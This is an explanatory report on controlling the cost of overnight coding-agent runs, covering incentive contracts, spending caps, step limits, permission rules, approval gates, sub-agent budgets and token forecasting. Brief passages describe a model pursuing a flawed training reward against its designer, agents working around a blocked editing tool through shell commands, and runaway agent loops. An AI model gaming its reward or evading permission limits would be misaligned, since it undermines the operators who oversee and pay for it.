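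If the project needs only one breakthrough, the best contract has a fixed deadline of ln[(λΠ − *c*)/φ]/λ hours and a reward that shrinks over time. Suppose a breakthrough takes 10 hours of work on average (λ = 0.1), running the agent costs $2 an hour (*c*), diverting that money is worth $1 an hour to the agent (φ), and the project is worth $100 (Π). The deadline is then 20.8 hours, and the reward falls from about $31 at the start to $10 at the end. A longer deadline would make success more likely, but it would give the agent more time to divert money, so the principal would have to pay more to keep it working.

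A fixed deadline works badly when a task needs two breakthroughs. An agent that hasn't found the cause with five hours left has a 9% chance of finishing in time. With one hour left, the chance is 0.5%. The chance falls roughly with the square of the remaining time, while the benefit of diverting money falls only in proportion to it, so at some point the agent stops working.

If the principal could see the first breakthrough, it would end the project when the breakthrough was late. When only the agent can see it, that threat produces a false report just before the cut-off, followed by diversion until the final deadline. Green and Taylor show that the best contract instead has three parts, given here with the same figures as before:

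1. For the first 14 hours, the principal funds the project and asks no questions.
2. At this soft deadline, it asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent reports that it has, it gets 15.6 more hours to finish, and then the project ends.
3. If the agent reports that it hasn't, a probation begins. The principal ends the project at random, at a constant rate of about 6.4% an hour. If the agent reports a breakthrough before that happens, it gets the same 15.6 hours to finish.

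An agent without a breakthrough has nothing to gain by lying. A false report would give it 15.6 hours to divert money, which is worth $15.60, the same as staying honestly on probation. An agent that has made the breakthrough does better by reporting it, because 15.6 hours will probably be enough and the probation could end at any moment.

The termination has to be random because a fixed end to the probation would only move the problem to a new date, and the agent would work less as that date approached. With a constant risk of termination, the agent has the same reason to keep working throughout the probation.

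Under this contract the example project succeeds 76% of the time, and the principal's expected profit is $16.29. If neither side could see the first breakthrough, the best contract would be a simple deadline, with an expected profit of $15.13. Asking for unverifiable reports therefore raises expected profit by only about 8% in this example. The agent's expected reward is about $29.50, more than the principal's profit, because the principal can't impose fines and has to use rewards to get honest reports.

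Green and Taylor also find that the principal benefits if filing a report takes the agent a little effort. This deters false claims, and an agent that finishes before the soft deadline never has to file a report. The principal does better, too, when the first stage is somewhat harder than the second.

The contract works only if the principal carries out the random terminations, which is difficult for a manager who would rather give a promising project another day. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that can suffer late setbacks, and find that a sponsor who can't commit to a lottery gives the contractor more time instead. Green and Taylor note that the principal may secretly draw the termination date in advance. Software makes this commitment easier, because a company could have a program draw the date before a run starts and keep it out of the agent's prompt.

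The model also assumes that the agent knows whether it has made the breakthrough. A coding agent can sincerely report that it has found the cause of a fault and be wrong, and rewarding honesty does not correct that mistake.

### Whose incentives?

A language model doesn't pay for its tokens and can't spend a reward, so the financial incentives fall on the firms and people around it. A firm that sells repairs for a fixed fee and buys tokens from someone else gains by spending too little, as in the model by Sreenivas and Larson, while a vendor that charges per token gains from long runs.

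The firm's own employees have incentives too. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models a provider, a firm and an employee. Under token pricing, the provider bills for tokens, the employee draws a salary, and the firm keeps what is left. An employee who decides how long an agent runs therefore bears none of the cost. Under the paper's alternative, the provider receives 20% of the value of each verified fix and the employee receives 10%.

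A model's behaviour comes from its training, so if a developer rewards passing tests and doesn't penalise token use, the model may learn to use tokens freely even when nobody profits from it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a training reward to an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. Contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. Reward designers face similar obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard flawed rewards as routine and largely unavoidable.

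They acknowledge that a human employee arrives with their own interests, while a designer chooses an AI system's goal. But once a system has learned from a flawed reward, it may pursue that reward against the designer's interests, which puts the two in conflict much like a principal and an agent.

One lesson they take from economics is that when only part of a task can be measured, it may be best to weaken the reward for that part. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. The same could happen with a coding agent if its developer rewards it for passing tests, which are easy to count, but not for writing readable code, which is harder to measure. This advice is for the developer, not for the company with the overnight repairs.

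People fill the gaps in their contracts with shared norms. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a worker who is paid to carry boxes will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, but a robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock it over. A language model, unlike that robot, has learned from text in which people avoid breaking vases. It may still not apply such norms during a long run, so a company that cares about the vase can forbid the agent to enter that part of the room.

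A more basic objection to applying contract theory to models is that the theory assumes an agent with stable preferences who works out the best response to any contract. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) observes that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does, can act on it. Promising a bonus in a prompt may have no effect on a model's behavior, or a different effect each time.

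The evidence is mixed on whether language models respond to incentives as theory predicts. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models responded to contracts, to whether others could observe them, and to social framing. The last of these suggests that the wording of an offer can matter as well as its terms. In one of those studies, by Kirshner and colleagues, models came closer to the theory's predictions when they deliberated more. When Sreenivas and Larson replaced their learning algorithm with a strong language model, the language model mostly chose the right model for the contract but not the right number of tokens.

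This makes rewards and random deadlines unreliable ways to steer the model itself. A hard cap doesn't have this weakness, because it stops the run whatever the model's preferences are. The case for contracts with suppliers still holds, because suppliers want money and can calculate how to earn it.

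## Which limits can be set, and what happens when one is reached?

When a run reaches a hard cap, some tools end it and some pause it. Most let the current request finish first. Some settings that look like caps only send an email.

The company with the overnight repairs can choose among these:

| Limit | Who enforces it | What it counts | What happens at the limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
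| Per-request token ceiling | Model provider | Tokens generated in one response | The response breaks off | The number of requests |
| Step limit | Harness | Rounds | The run ends, often resumably | The cost of each round |
| Timeout | Harness | Elapsed or working time | The run ends at the next check | Fast spending by parallel agents |
| Spending cap on a run | Platform, harness or gateway | Price of tokens and some tools | The run pauses or ends | Cheap, harmful actions |
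| Monthly alert | Nobody | Costs of an account or project | Someone gets a message and the run continues | Everything spent afterwards |
| Monthly hard limit | Provider's billing system | Costs of an account or project | The provider rejects new requests | Which run caused the cost |
| Advisory budget | Nobody | New tokens in a task | The model should wrap up | A model that carries on |
| Permission list | Harness | Nothing; it checks each action against rules | The action fails and the run continues | Loops of permitted actions |
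| Approval gate | A person or a program | Nothing; it holds certain actions for review | The run waits | Harm the approver doesn't notice |

### Tokens, steps and time

A per-request ceiling of 4,000 tokens still allows an agent that makes 300 requests to generate 1.2 million tokens. The ceiling may not cover all the tokens billed for a single request, either. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) warns that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens outside such ceilings, and names OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's extended thinking as examples. This is doubtful for Anthropic, because its *Task budgets* describes the ceiling as a hard cap on generated tokens and advises setting it high enough to leave room for thinking.

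Step limits apply to the whole run. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents, gives the example of an agent that runs some failing tests, reads two files, and then edits one and reruns the tests. A limit of two rounds would stop it just before the edit, so the principal would pay for the diagnosis without getting a repair. When a run reaches the limit, the kit returns an error instead of an answer, along with the cost so far and an identifier for resuming the run with its history intact. The kit sets no limit on steps or money by default. OpenAI's kit also raises an error when a run exceeds its step limit, according to the company's *Running agents*.

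A session can last longer than its time limit. *Budget*, which documents an agent tool from the software company Docker, explains that the tool's time limit counts only the time agents spend working. Otherwise a session could expire while its user was away. The tool checks the limit between rounds and doesn't interrupt a command that has already started. If an agent starts a test suite that hangs, the tool never reaches its next check, so the command needs its own timeout.

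### Spending caps on a single run

Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs agents on the company's own platform. Anthropic's *Session budgets* explains how to cap the cost of a single session. The platform adds up the session's tokens at list price, its web searches at one cent each, and its running time at 8 cents an hour. It compares the total with the cap before every request to the model. The session pauses once the total reaches the cap, but a request that began under the cap still finishes.

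In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) demonstrates a spending cap on a market-research agent told to keep researching until it is confident that its report is complete. Avilla set the cap at 10 cents. The agent made eleven tool calls, ten of them web searches, and paused after about 14 seconds of work, having spent 12 cents. It had not yet written any of the report. Avilla then tried to lower the cap to 1 cent, but the platform rejected the change because the agent had already spent more. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed without a new instruction and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83. Avilla writes that the cap counts only tokens, but under Anthropic's current rules it also counts searches. At the current price, the ten searches would account for 10 of the 12 cents.

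The size of an overshoot depends on the cost of one request, not on the cap, so the two cents that made a 20% overshoot here would hardly matter on a cap of $5. Long runs can overshoot by more, because requests get bigger as the history grows. The hundred-round run described at the start of this report ends with a prompt of 208,000 tokens, about 21 times the size of the first. If ten agents share a session, each may finish one request after the total passes the cap.

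Pausing preserves the agent's files and history, so the agent could still use the searches that the first 12 cents of Avilla's run paid for. If a run pauses at 2 a.m., however, nobody is awake to raise the cap. Avilla suggests that the platform notify a supervising program, which can decide whether to raise it. A long pause can also be expensive, because if the cache has expired by morning, the first request has to process the whole history again. At the prices Medisetty gives, a history of 208,000 tokens then costs as much as 260,000 ordinary input tokens, instead of the 20,800 it would cost if the cache were still available.

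Other tools handle the same moment differently:

- Docker's tool ends the run and doesn't offer to continue. Anyone who wants a higher budget has to edit the configuration file. Docker reasons that the user set the ceiling deliberately. Its step limit is softer and does offer to continue.
- GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a "soft cap" that it checks after each model call. When a session reaches it, GitHub's software blocks the next call until the user decides what to do. Despite the name, this is about as strict as Anthropic's "hard" budget.
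- Anthropic's kit returns an error, just as it does for the step limit.
- LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* puts the cap in a gateway, a program that passes requests between the agent and the model provider. The gateway rejects requests once the session has exceeded its budget, so the cap doesn't depend on the agent's own harness. Its counters expire after an hour by default, a setting to check before an overnight run.

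All of these caps count money already spent. Khan built a tool that instead reserves an estimate of the next call's cost and refuses the call if the reservation would exceed the cap. It never exceeded the cap in 160 live tests, but its default estimates are four to six times the actual cost. With $1 left, it would reserve $1 to $1.50 for a call that costs 25 cents, and could stop the run with most of that dollar unspent. Counting the tokens exactly before each call brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds about one to two seconds per call. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line counter using the same estimates did as well as the full tool.

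A dollar cap also works only if the model's price is known. Docker's tool displays a warning when a model has no listed price but counts it as free, so an agent using that model can spend without limit. Anthropic refuses to create a budgeted session with such a model.

### Monthly alerts and monthly limits

A provider's billing system offers coarser protection. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail until someone raises the limit or the month ends. Either can cover a whole organisation or one project. OpenAI hasn't always offered hard limits. An older thread on its user forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, explains that the "monthly budget" of the time only sent alerts.

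OpenAI warns that a hard limit can interrupt production traffic. If the company's invoicing product also uses OpenAI's models, one runaway repair agent could exhaust the organisation's limit and take the product offline. Putting the agent in a separate project with its own limit avoids this, as long as the organisation's limit is high enough to cover both the agent's limit and the product's usage.

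Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* also distinguishes alerts from enforced caps, but lists more exceptions. Each cap covers one service in one project. When a cap is reached, requests in progress still finish, and storage and rented servers keep running and costing money. Someone who lifts a cap during the month disables it until the next month, unless they raise the budget amount. An engineer who lifts the cap to finish one urgent repair could therefore leave every later run that month uncapped.

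Neither company enforces its limit instantly. OpenAI expects recorded spending to exceed the limit slightly. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for the spend caps in AI Studio, and users must pay for whatever they spend in that time. An agent spending at the rate of Avilla's would use about $5 in ten minutes, and a hundred such agents would use over $500.

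A monthly limit and a cap on each run protect against different mistakes. When a company schedules regular sessions on Anthropic's platform, the platform applies the cap to each session separately. A nightly batch of 100 repairs with a cap of $4 each can therefore cost $400 every night, plus any overshoot. A monthly limit would restrict the total, but it could not stop one hopeless repair from using up money meant for the others.

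### Countdowns for the agent

A company can tell an agent how much of its budget is left instead of stopping it from outside. Anthropic's task budgets do this by inserting a running countdown of tokens into the text that the model processes. The model can then use its last tokens to summarise what it has found, whereas Avilla's agent paused without having written anything.

Anthropic illustrates how tokens are counted with an agent that checks a program for security problems. The agent has a budget of 100,000 tokens and makes three requests. In the first, the model generates 5,000 tokens, including a command that lists the program's dependencies. The second request adds 2,800 tokens of output from that command, and the model generates 4,000 more. The third adds 1,200 tokens of search output, and the model writes a 6,000-token report.

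| Request | Tokens sent | New tokens counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | about 7,800 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | about 13,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The loop uses 19,000 tokens of its budget because the countdown includes each piece of text only once, however often the harness resends it, while the bill includes the resent text too. The difference is small over three requests, but the hundred-round run produces only about 200,000 tokens of new text and, even with caching, costs as much as 1.3 million ordinary input tokens. So a company can't work out what a task budget will cost by multiplying it by the price of a token.

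Nothing enforces the countdown. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and says the model may exceed it when stopping would be more disruptive than finishing. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* also warned that the model might decline the task or stop early if the budget was very small.

Anthropic's Managed Agents support session budgets, which set a hard cap in dollars, but not task budgets, which give the agent a countdown. A company that wants both has to run the agent itself and add its own spending cap. After compacting the history, its harness has to report how much budget remains, or the countdown restarts from the full amount. Updating that figure with every request makes the run more expensive, because each change invalidates part of the cache.

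### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent that starts sub-agents can multiply its spending. If a repair agent with a $4 cap starts ten sub-agents and each gets its own $4 cap, the repair can cost $44. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, and nobody noticed until the invoice arrived.

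One remedy is a shared budget. All the agents in an Anthropic session draw on the same cap, and Docker's agents share a budget whenever their configurations name the same one. Anthropic's kit counts sub-agents' spending towards the main agent's cap. When the total reaches the cap, the kit starts no new sub-agents and stops any still working in the background. But one sub-agent stuck in a loop can use all of a shared budget before the others finish.

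The alternative is to divide the budget in advance. Ye and Tan's conservation rule requires the agents' total use of every resource to stay within the system's budget:

Σ*ⱼ* *cⱼ*⁽*ʳ*⁾ ≤ *B*⁽*ʳ*⁾ for every resource *r*,

where *cⱼ*⁽*ʳ*⁾ is the amount of resource *r* that agent *j* uses and *B*⁽*ʳ*⁾ is the total budget. To guarantee this, a parent may not give its sub-agents budgets that add up to more than its own. The same rule applies when sub-agents start helpers, so the first budget limits the whole tree.

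Fixed shares can leave one sub-agent short while another has money to spare. Ye and Tan therefore hold back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, and return unused money to it. Suppose a parent with $10 keeps $1 and gives three sub-agents $3 each. The first finishes after spending $1.80, so the reserve grows to $2.20. If the second needs more, the parent can raise its share to as much as $5.20. Even if the second and third then spend their full shares, the total does not exceed $10.

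A shared budget can also fail because of timing. Several sub-agents may check the balance at the same moment, find enough money, and all start expensive calls before the software records any of the spending. Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed incidents, drawn from public bug reports across 21 agent frameworks, includes 11 overruns traced to this timing problem. The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan went looking for them. In an experiment, software with this flaw exceeded its budget in all 30 runs, while an ordinary counter that let only one agent at a time check and update the balance never did. Khan's own tool gives programmers an error before the program can run if they let two agents use the same budget.

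### Testing a full contract

Ye and Tan propose writing these limits into a formal contract with seven parts. For the invoice fault, the contract might read as follows:

- **Inputs (*I*)**: the fault report and the code.
- **Outputs (*O*)**: a code change and a new test, with a minimum standard of quality.
- **Skills (*S*)**: the tools the agent may use.
- **Resources (*R*)**: at most 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to the model and $5.
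- **Time (*T*)**: a start time and a maximum duration.
- **Success criteria (Φ)**: conditions with weights, such as "the new test passes". The agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the conditions it has met add up to a set threshold.
- **Termination conditions (Ψ)**: events that end the run regardless of success, such as using up any one resource.

Every active contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated, so the company at least has a record of why each run stopped. The software that enforces a contract can act only between calls, because a call's token count isn't available until the call ends.

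The researchers tested the idea in four experiments, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash or the smaller Flash-Lite. In the first, one agent wrote solutions to 70 short programming problems and another tested them and requested revisions. Each problem ran once under a contract, with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three iterations, and once with no token limit and up to six iterations. Under the contract, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate also fell, from 60.0% to 52.9%, or five fewer problems solved. They report that this drop was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

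It's also unclear which part of the contract saved the tokens. The average contracted run used only 7% of its token budget, so the cap can rarely have mattered. The contract also halved the maximum number of iterations and told the agents how much budget they had left, and the experiment didn't test these changes separately. Token use without a contract varied enormously between problems, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the saving. Preventing those runs would help a company worried about runaway agents, but a contract probably wouldn't cut token use on a typical repair by 90%.

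In the second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics with a combined budget of 100,000 tokens. The budgets the system assigned never added up to more than the total, but this mainly confirms that the software works, since it checks the sum before assigning any budget. The more informative result is that one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000, or 40% over, by the time the system stopped it. The quality of the reports varied much less under contracts, though most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract.

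A third experiment gave 50 logic puzzles to a model under three types of contract:

| Contract | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

The agent solved eight more puzzles and timed out eight fewer times under the balanced contract than under the urgent one. If every timeout counted as a failure, the longer time limit could explain the whole rise from 70% to 86%, which Ye and Tan interpret as a trade-off between quality and resources. In that case, the extra reasoning may not have produced any more correct answers among the runs that finished.

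In the last experiment, agents had to write public statements about 24 invented crises. An explicit quality target and limits on iterations reduced token use by 23%, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it.

The experiments cover 194 cases in total, on short artificial tasks and with small models from 2025. They show that a program can enforce such contracts between calls and stop some runaway loops. They provide little evidence of how much a contract would save or cost in a night of real software repairs.

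### Limits on actions

A command that deletes the company's entire invoice database might cost a fraction of a cent, so no spending cap would prevent it. Session budgets also don't cover costs outside the session. If the agent rents a server from another provider, the rent doesn't count towards Anthropic's cap and can continue after the session has paused.

Permission rules can block such actions in advance, though the settings are easy to misread. In Anthropic's kit, a list of "allowed" tools only exempts those tools from approval, and the agent can still use other tools if someone approves them. To forbid a tool, the company must put it on a separate list of disallowed tools, which overrides every other setting. For unattended runs, one mode rejects everything the company hasn't approved beforehand. Rules can also cover individual commands, which matters because an agent that can't use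 the editing tool can still change files if it can run any command.

An action refused by the harness doesn't end the run. The model is told of the refusal and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it can't proceed. Each new attempt costs money. A permission list also doesn't stop an agent that repeats permitted actions, such as the one Avilla imagines retrying an unreliable test until morning. Only a limit on steps, time or money would stop that agent.

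With an approval gate, the harness holds a proposed action until it is accepted or rejected. In Anthropic's kit, the decision can come from a person, a program written by the company running the agent, or a model that classifies requests. OpenAI's kit can also pause a run for approval, and the company can later resume it from its saved state. After an Anthropic session reaches its budget, the platform still records an answer to a pending request, but it doesn't let the agent continue until someone raises or removes the cap.

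Approval also takes time. If the agent asks at 11 p.m. for permission to run a database command and nobody answers until 8 a.m., work on that repair stops for nine hours. The company could instead let the agent edit and test freely in a separate copy of the code, forbid it to touch the live product, and have an engineer decide in the morning whether to merge each repair.

Making each repair in a separate copy of the program also reduces the harm from a badly timed spending cap. A cap might stop the agent after it has changed a function the whole program shares but before it has run the tests. The engineers can then continue the repair or discard it, and the unfinished change doesn't affect the other repairs.

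## How large should a budget be, and can the cost be forecast?

Each of these limits needs a number. To choose one, the company with the overnight repairs would like to know what a repair will cost, but the same agent can spend very different amounts on the same fault on different nights.

### How much the cost varies

Bai and colleagues ran each of their eight models four times on each of 500 faults. At the extreme, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same fault. Typically, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Four runs show the range only roughly, and more would have widened it. Runs also varied most on the faults that were expensive on average, so costs are hardest to predict where the company has the most money at stake.

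Token use varied even more between faults. Averaged over repeated runs, the fault with the highest token use took about 7 million more tokens than the one with the lowest. Experts had rated each fault's difficulty by estimating how long a professional developer would need for it, but these ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with token use (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1). Leaving ties aside, the two measures put about 66% of pairs of faults in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Of the faults that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average for faults expected to take over an hour.

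Accuracy levelled off after the second cheapest of the four attempts, but a company that capped all runs at that cost could still lose some repairs. Attempts that take a wrong turn tend to cost more and fail more often, but some expensive attempts succeed. To choose a cap, the company needs to know how many runs succeed at each level of spending.

### Asking the agent for an estimate

Bai and colleagues asked each agent to forecast its own token use. They let it run existing tests and gave it a worked example that divided a repair into stages, from exploring the code to final review. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. For input tokens, which make up most of the bill, the highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi K2.

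A correlation of 0.39 means that the forecasts explain about 15% of the variation in token use. Even if the company corrected them with the best-fitting straight line, its typical error would be only about 8% smaller than if it used the overall average as its forecast for every fault.

The underestimates were largest for input tokens, where the forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use ran into the millions. Adding the same number of tokens to every forecast would not fix this, because repairs that use many tokens need a much larger correction than those that use few. When the worked example was removed from the request, most models failed to produce usable estimates. The two that did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated by more than before, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

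A forecast of this kind also costs money. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair itself, and Sonnet 4.5 used 32%. Two older models, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the repair.

### Forecasting while the agent works

Another approach is to learn from records of past runs and revise the forecast as each new run unfolds. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this without extra calls to a language model. Updating the forecast after each call in a run takes about 33 milliseconds in total per run.

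TokenCast treats a run as a chain of segments, each made up of one or more calls to the model. Three numbers describe a segment:

- *n*, the number of calls;
- *g*, the number of tokens by which the prompt grows during the segment;
- *b*, the tokens used beyond what the calls would need if each one only resent the segment's first prompt.

If the first prompt has *L* tokens, the segment uses *nL* + *b* tokens. The next segment starts with a prompt that is *g* tokens longer, and every one of its calls sends that extra text again. When segment 2 follows segment 1, the values of *n* and *g* therefore simply add up, but *b* gains an extra term:

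*b* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *n*₂*g*₁.

This term accounts for almost half the input tokens in the hundred-round run from the start of this report, which has a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per round. Ignoring output tokens, the first fifty rounds have *n* = 50, *g* = 100,000 and *b* = 2.45 million. The last fifty have the same three values but start from a prompt of 110,000 tokens. The combined *b* is 2.45 million + 2.45 million + 50 × 100,000, or 9.9 million, where the last 5 million are text from the first half that the harness resends during the second. Adding 100 × 10,000 for the original prompt gives the total of 10.9 million.

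The forecaster predicts the three numbers for the next segment and for the rest of the run, and uses this formula to combine them. It also predicts the remaining tokens directly, and another model merges the two predictions. Once a run is under way, the most informative facts are the length of the last prompt, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since it last made progress.

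Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks, using six models and two harnesses. The tasks included software repairs, search questions, knowledge questions and questions about long documents. They compared TokenCast with three methods designed to predict the length of a model's answers, which they adapted to agents, and with asking the agent itself. These are the average errors for GPT-5.4 on software faults, in tokens:

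| Method | Forecast of the total, before the start | Forecast of the remainder, during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict the past median | 179,000 | 130,000 |
| Ask the agent | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| Best answer-length method | 157,000 | 115,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Runs in this group used 476,000 tokens on average, so even the best forecast made before a run started was off by about 30% of that average. It was only a fifth more accurate than predicting the same past median for every fault.

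Across all models and types of task, TokenCast's forecasts made before a run started had errors on average 2.2% larger than the strongest rival's. Its forecasts made during the run had errors 27.8% smaller. The comparison favors the rivals, because the researchers picked the best one separately for each model and type of task, and a company could not know beforehand which rival that would be. Still, there is little evidence that any method can accurately forecast the cost of a single run before it begins.

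A company may care more about the range of likely costs than a single figure. The researchers produced intervals that should contain the actual cost 90% of the time. Before the run started, TokenCast's intervals did so 82.0% of the time and the agents' own intervals 52.7%. TokenCast's intervals were also more than twice as wide. The researchers had widened them using the errors on a separate set of tasks, but left the agents' intervals unchanged. A company could widen an agent's intervals in the same way, which would probably close part of the gap. During the run, TokenCast's intervals contained the actual cost 91.2% of the time and the agents' intervals 77.0%.

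TokenCast updates its forecast as an agent works. Before one repair began, it predicted 195,000 tokens, with a range of 105,000 to 334,000. At the fourteenth call, the agent couldn't reproduce the fault because a software library had dropped a feature, and the forecast rose to 282,000. One call later the agent had found a workaround, and the forecast fell to 252,000. The run used 243,000. In another run, a model answered a question about a long document in its first call but couldn't save the answer because a file of that name already existed. Fixing this took five more calls, each of which resent about 130,000 tokens, so the run used 787,000 tokens instead of the predicted 526,000.

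To measure what such forecasts could save, Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs by GPT-5.4 under seven caps. An ordinary cap stops a run once it has used the permitted tokens, while TokenCast stops it as soon as the forecast total exceeds the cap. The researchers tuned how conservative the forecast was so that as many runs reached their recorded end as under the ordinary cap.

| Cap | Runs that reach their end | Tokens per run, ordinary cap | Tokens per run, with forecasts | Saving |
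|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 35% |
| 234,000 | 50% | 190,700 | 141,200 | 26% |
| 357,000 | 70% | 237,400 | 197,200 | 17% |
| 604,000 | 90% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 8% |

The average saving over all seven caps was 21.3%, but the largest savings come from caps that cut off most runs, which few companies would choose. Caps that let 70 to 90% of runs finish save 8 to 17%. A finished run also may not have fixed the fault. GPT-5.4's repairs were correct in only 36 or 41% of runs, depending on the harness, and the replay doesn't measure how many good repairs each method would have stopped.

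Asking the agent for a fresh estimate after every call used more tokens than it saved. Total token use was 5% higher than with the ordinary cap at the tightest setting and 76% higher at the loosest.

### When a higher cap pays

The size of a budget should depend on what success is worth as well as on the forecast cost. When finishing a repair will cost another $6, a company should stop if the repair is worth $5 and continue if it is worth $50.

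Let *F*(*c*) be the share of runs that succeed at a cost of *c* dollars or less, and let *V* be the value of a success. Suppose a run ends when it succeeds or reaches the cap. Raising the cap from *c* to *d* adds *V*[*F*(*d*) − *F*(*c*)] to the expected value of a run. It also adds expected spending, but only on runs that reach *c* without succeeding. The company should raise the cap as long as the added value exceeds the added spending.

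For a very small increase of *h* dollars, the added spending is *h*[1 − *F*(*c*)], so the increase pays if

*V* × *f*(*c*) / [1 − *F*(*c*)] > 1,

where *f*(*c*) is the rate at which *F* rises at *c*. The fraction is the chance that one more dollar brings success to a run that has reached the cap. The money already spent doesn't appear in the formula, since stopping the run won't bring it back.

Suppose half of the company's repairs succeed at a cost of $1, another 20% at $2, 10% at $4 and 2% at $8. The remaining 18% never succeed. A success is worth $20.

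| Cap | Runs that succeed | Expected spending | Net value per repair | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | $1.00 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| $2 | 70% | $1.50 | $12.50 | $2.50 |
| $4 | 80% | $2.10 | $13.90 | $6.00 |
| $8 | 82% | $2.90 | $13.50 | $40.00 |

The best cap is $4. At that point 20% of the runs are still going, so raising the cap to $8 costs an average of 80 cents more per attempted repair. Only another 2% of attempts succeed, so each additional success costs $40, twice the $20 it is worth. This loss is easy to miss because the average cost per success with the $8 cap is only $3.54.

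The last column gives the best cap for any other value of a success. If a repair is worth less than $2, the company shouldn't run the agent. The best cap is $1 for values from $2 to $2.50, $2 for values up to $6, $4 for values up to $40 and $8 above that. The value of a success depends on what the company would do without the agent. If an engineer would otherwise spend an hour on the fault, and checking the agent's repair takes five minutes, a success probably saves more than $40 and the company should choose the $8 cap.

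Setting the cap too high can lose more or less money than setting it too low, depending on what success is worth. When success is worth $20, a cap of $8 loses 40 cents per repair compared with the best cap, while a cap of $2 loses $1.40. A company that is unsure should therefore lean towards a higher cap if success is worth many times the usual cost of a run. When success is worth only $5, the best cap is $2, and a cap of $8 loses more than a cap of $1.

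The company also has to consider caps more than one dollar higher. A $3 cap nets $12.20, less than a $2 cap, because no repair succeeds at $3. If the company raised the cap one dollar at a time and stopped when the result got worse, it would never reach $4. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses this weakness of short-sighted rules in a related problem, in which an agent can keep working or pay to pass the task on. Looking only one step ahead leaves out the value of being able to decide again later with better information.

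The remedy is to work backwards from the end. A run that has spent $4 without success has a 10% chance of succeeding for another $4. That chance is worth only $2, so the company should stop the run. A run that has spent $2 without success has a one-in-three chance of succeeding for another $2. That chance is worth $6.67, so the company should let the run continue. Repeating the calculation at $1 and at the start gives the same $13.90 as the table.

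This decision requires more than a progress report. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves a similar point for an agent that adds tools one at a time until it has all those a task requires. Even the exact probability that its current tools are sufficient doesn't determine whether it should add another, because that also depends on the next tool's price and the chance that it completes the set. Similarly, a correct report that a repair is 80% done doesn't include what the last 20% will cost or how likely it is to work.

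The replay by Ouyang and colleagues provides some real figures for the rule. As the ordinary cap rose from 174,000 tokens to 604,000, each additional run that finished required about 170,000 to 270,000 tokens, with no clear upward trend. Each additional correct repair, however, probably requires more tokens as the cap rises, because Bai and colleagues found lower accuracy on the faults that took more tokens.

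The cost of a whole night of repairs is much easier to predict than the cost of a single repair. With the $4 cap, a repair costs $1, $2 or $4, and the average is $2.10 with a standard deviation of $1.30. A hundred independent repairs cost $210 on average, with a standard deviation of only $13, so the total would exceed $240 on about one night in a hundred. This calculation fails if something makes all the repairs more expensive at once, such as a change of model.

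### Starting from the 99th percentile

Anthropic recommends setting its advisory task budgets by first running a representative sample of tasks without a budget and recording how many tokens each one uses. It suggests starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of those token counts, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds, and then testing higher and lower budgets.

It is sensible to start a countdown at a generous number, since a very small one can make the model give up early, but the same number would be a poor hard cap. In the worked example, 18% of repairs never succeed, so the 99th percentile of spending falls among the failures. If the agent gives up on those by itself after spending $15, the 99th percentile is $15, and a $15 cap nets $12.24 per repair, less than a $2 cap does.

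The company could leave out the failures and use the 99th percentile of successful runs, which is $8. That is closer to the right cap, but it is correct only if a success is worth more than $40. A percentile is calculated from past spending and doesn't account for what the results were worth.

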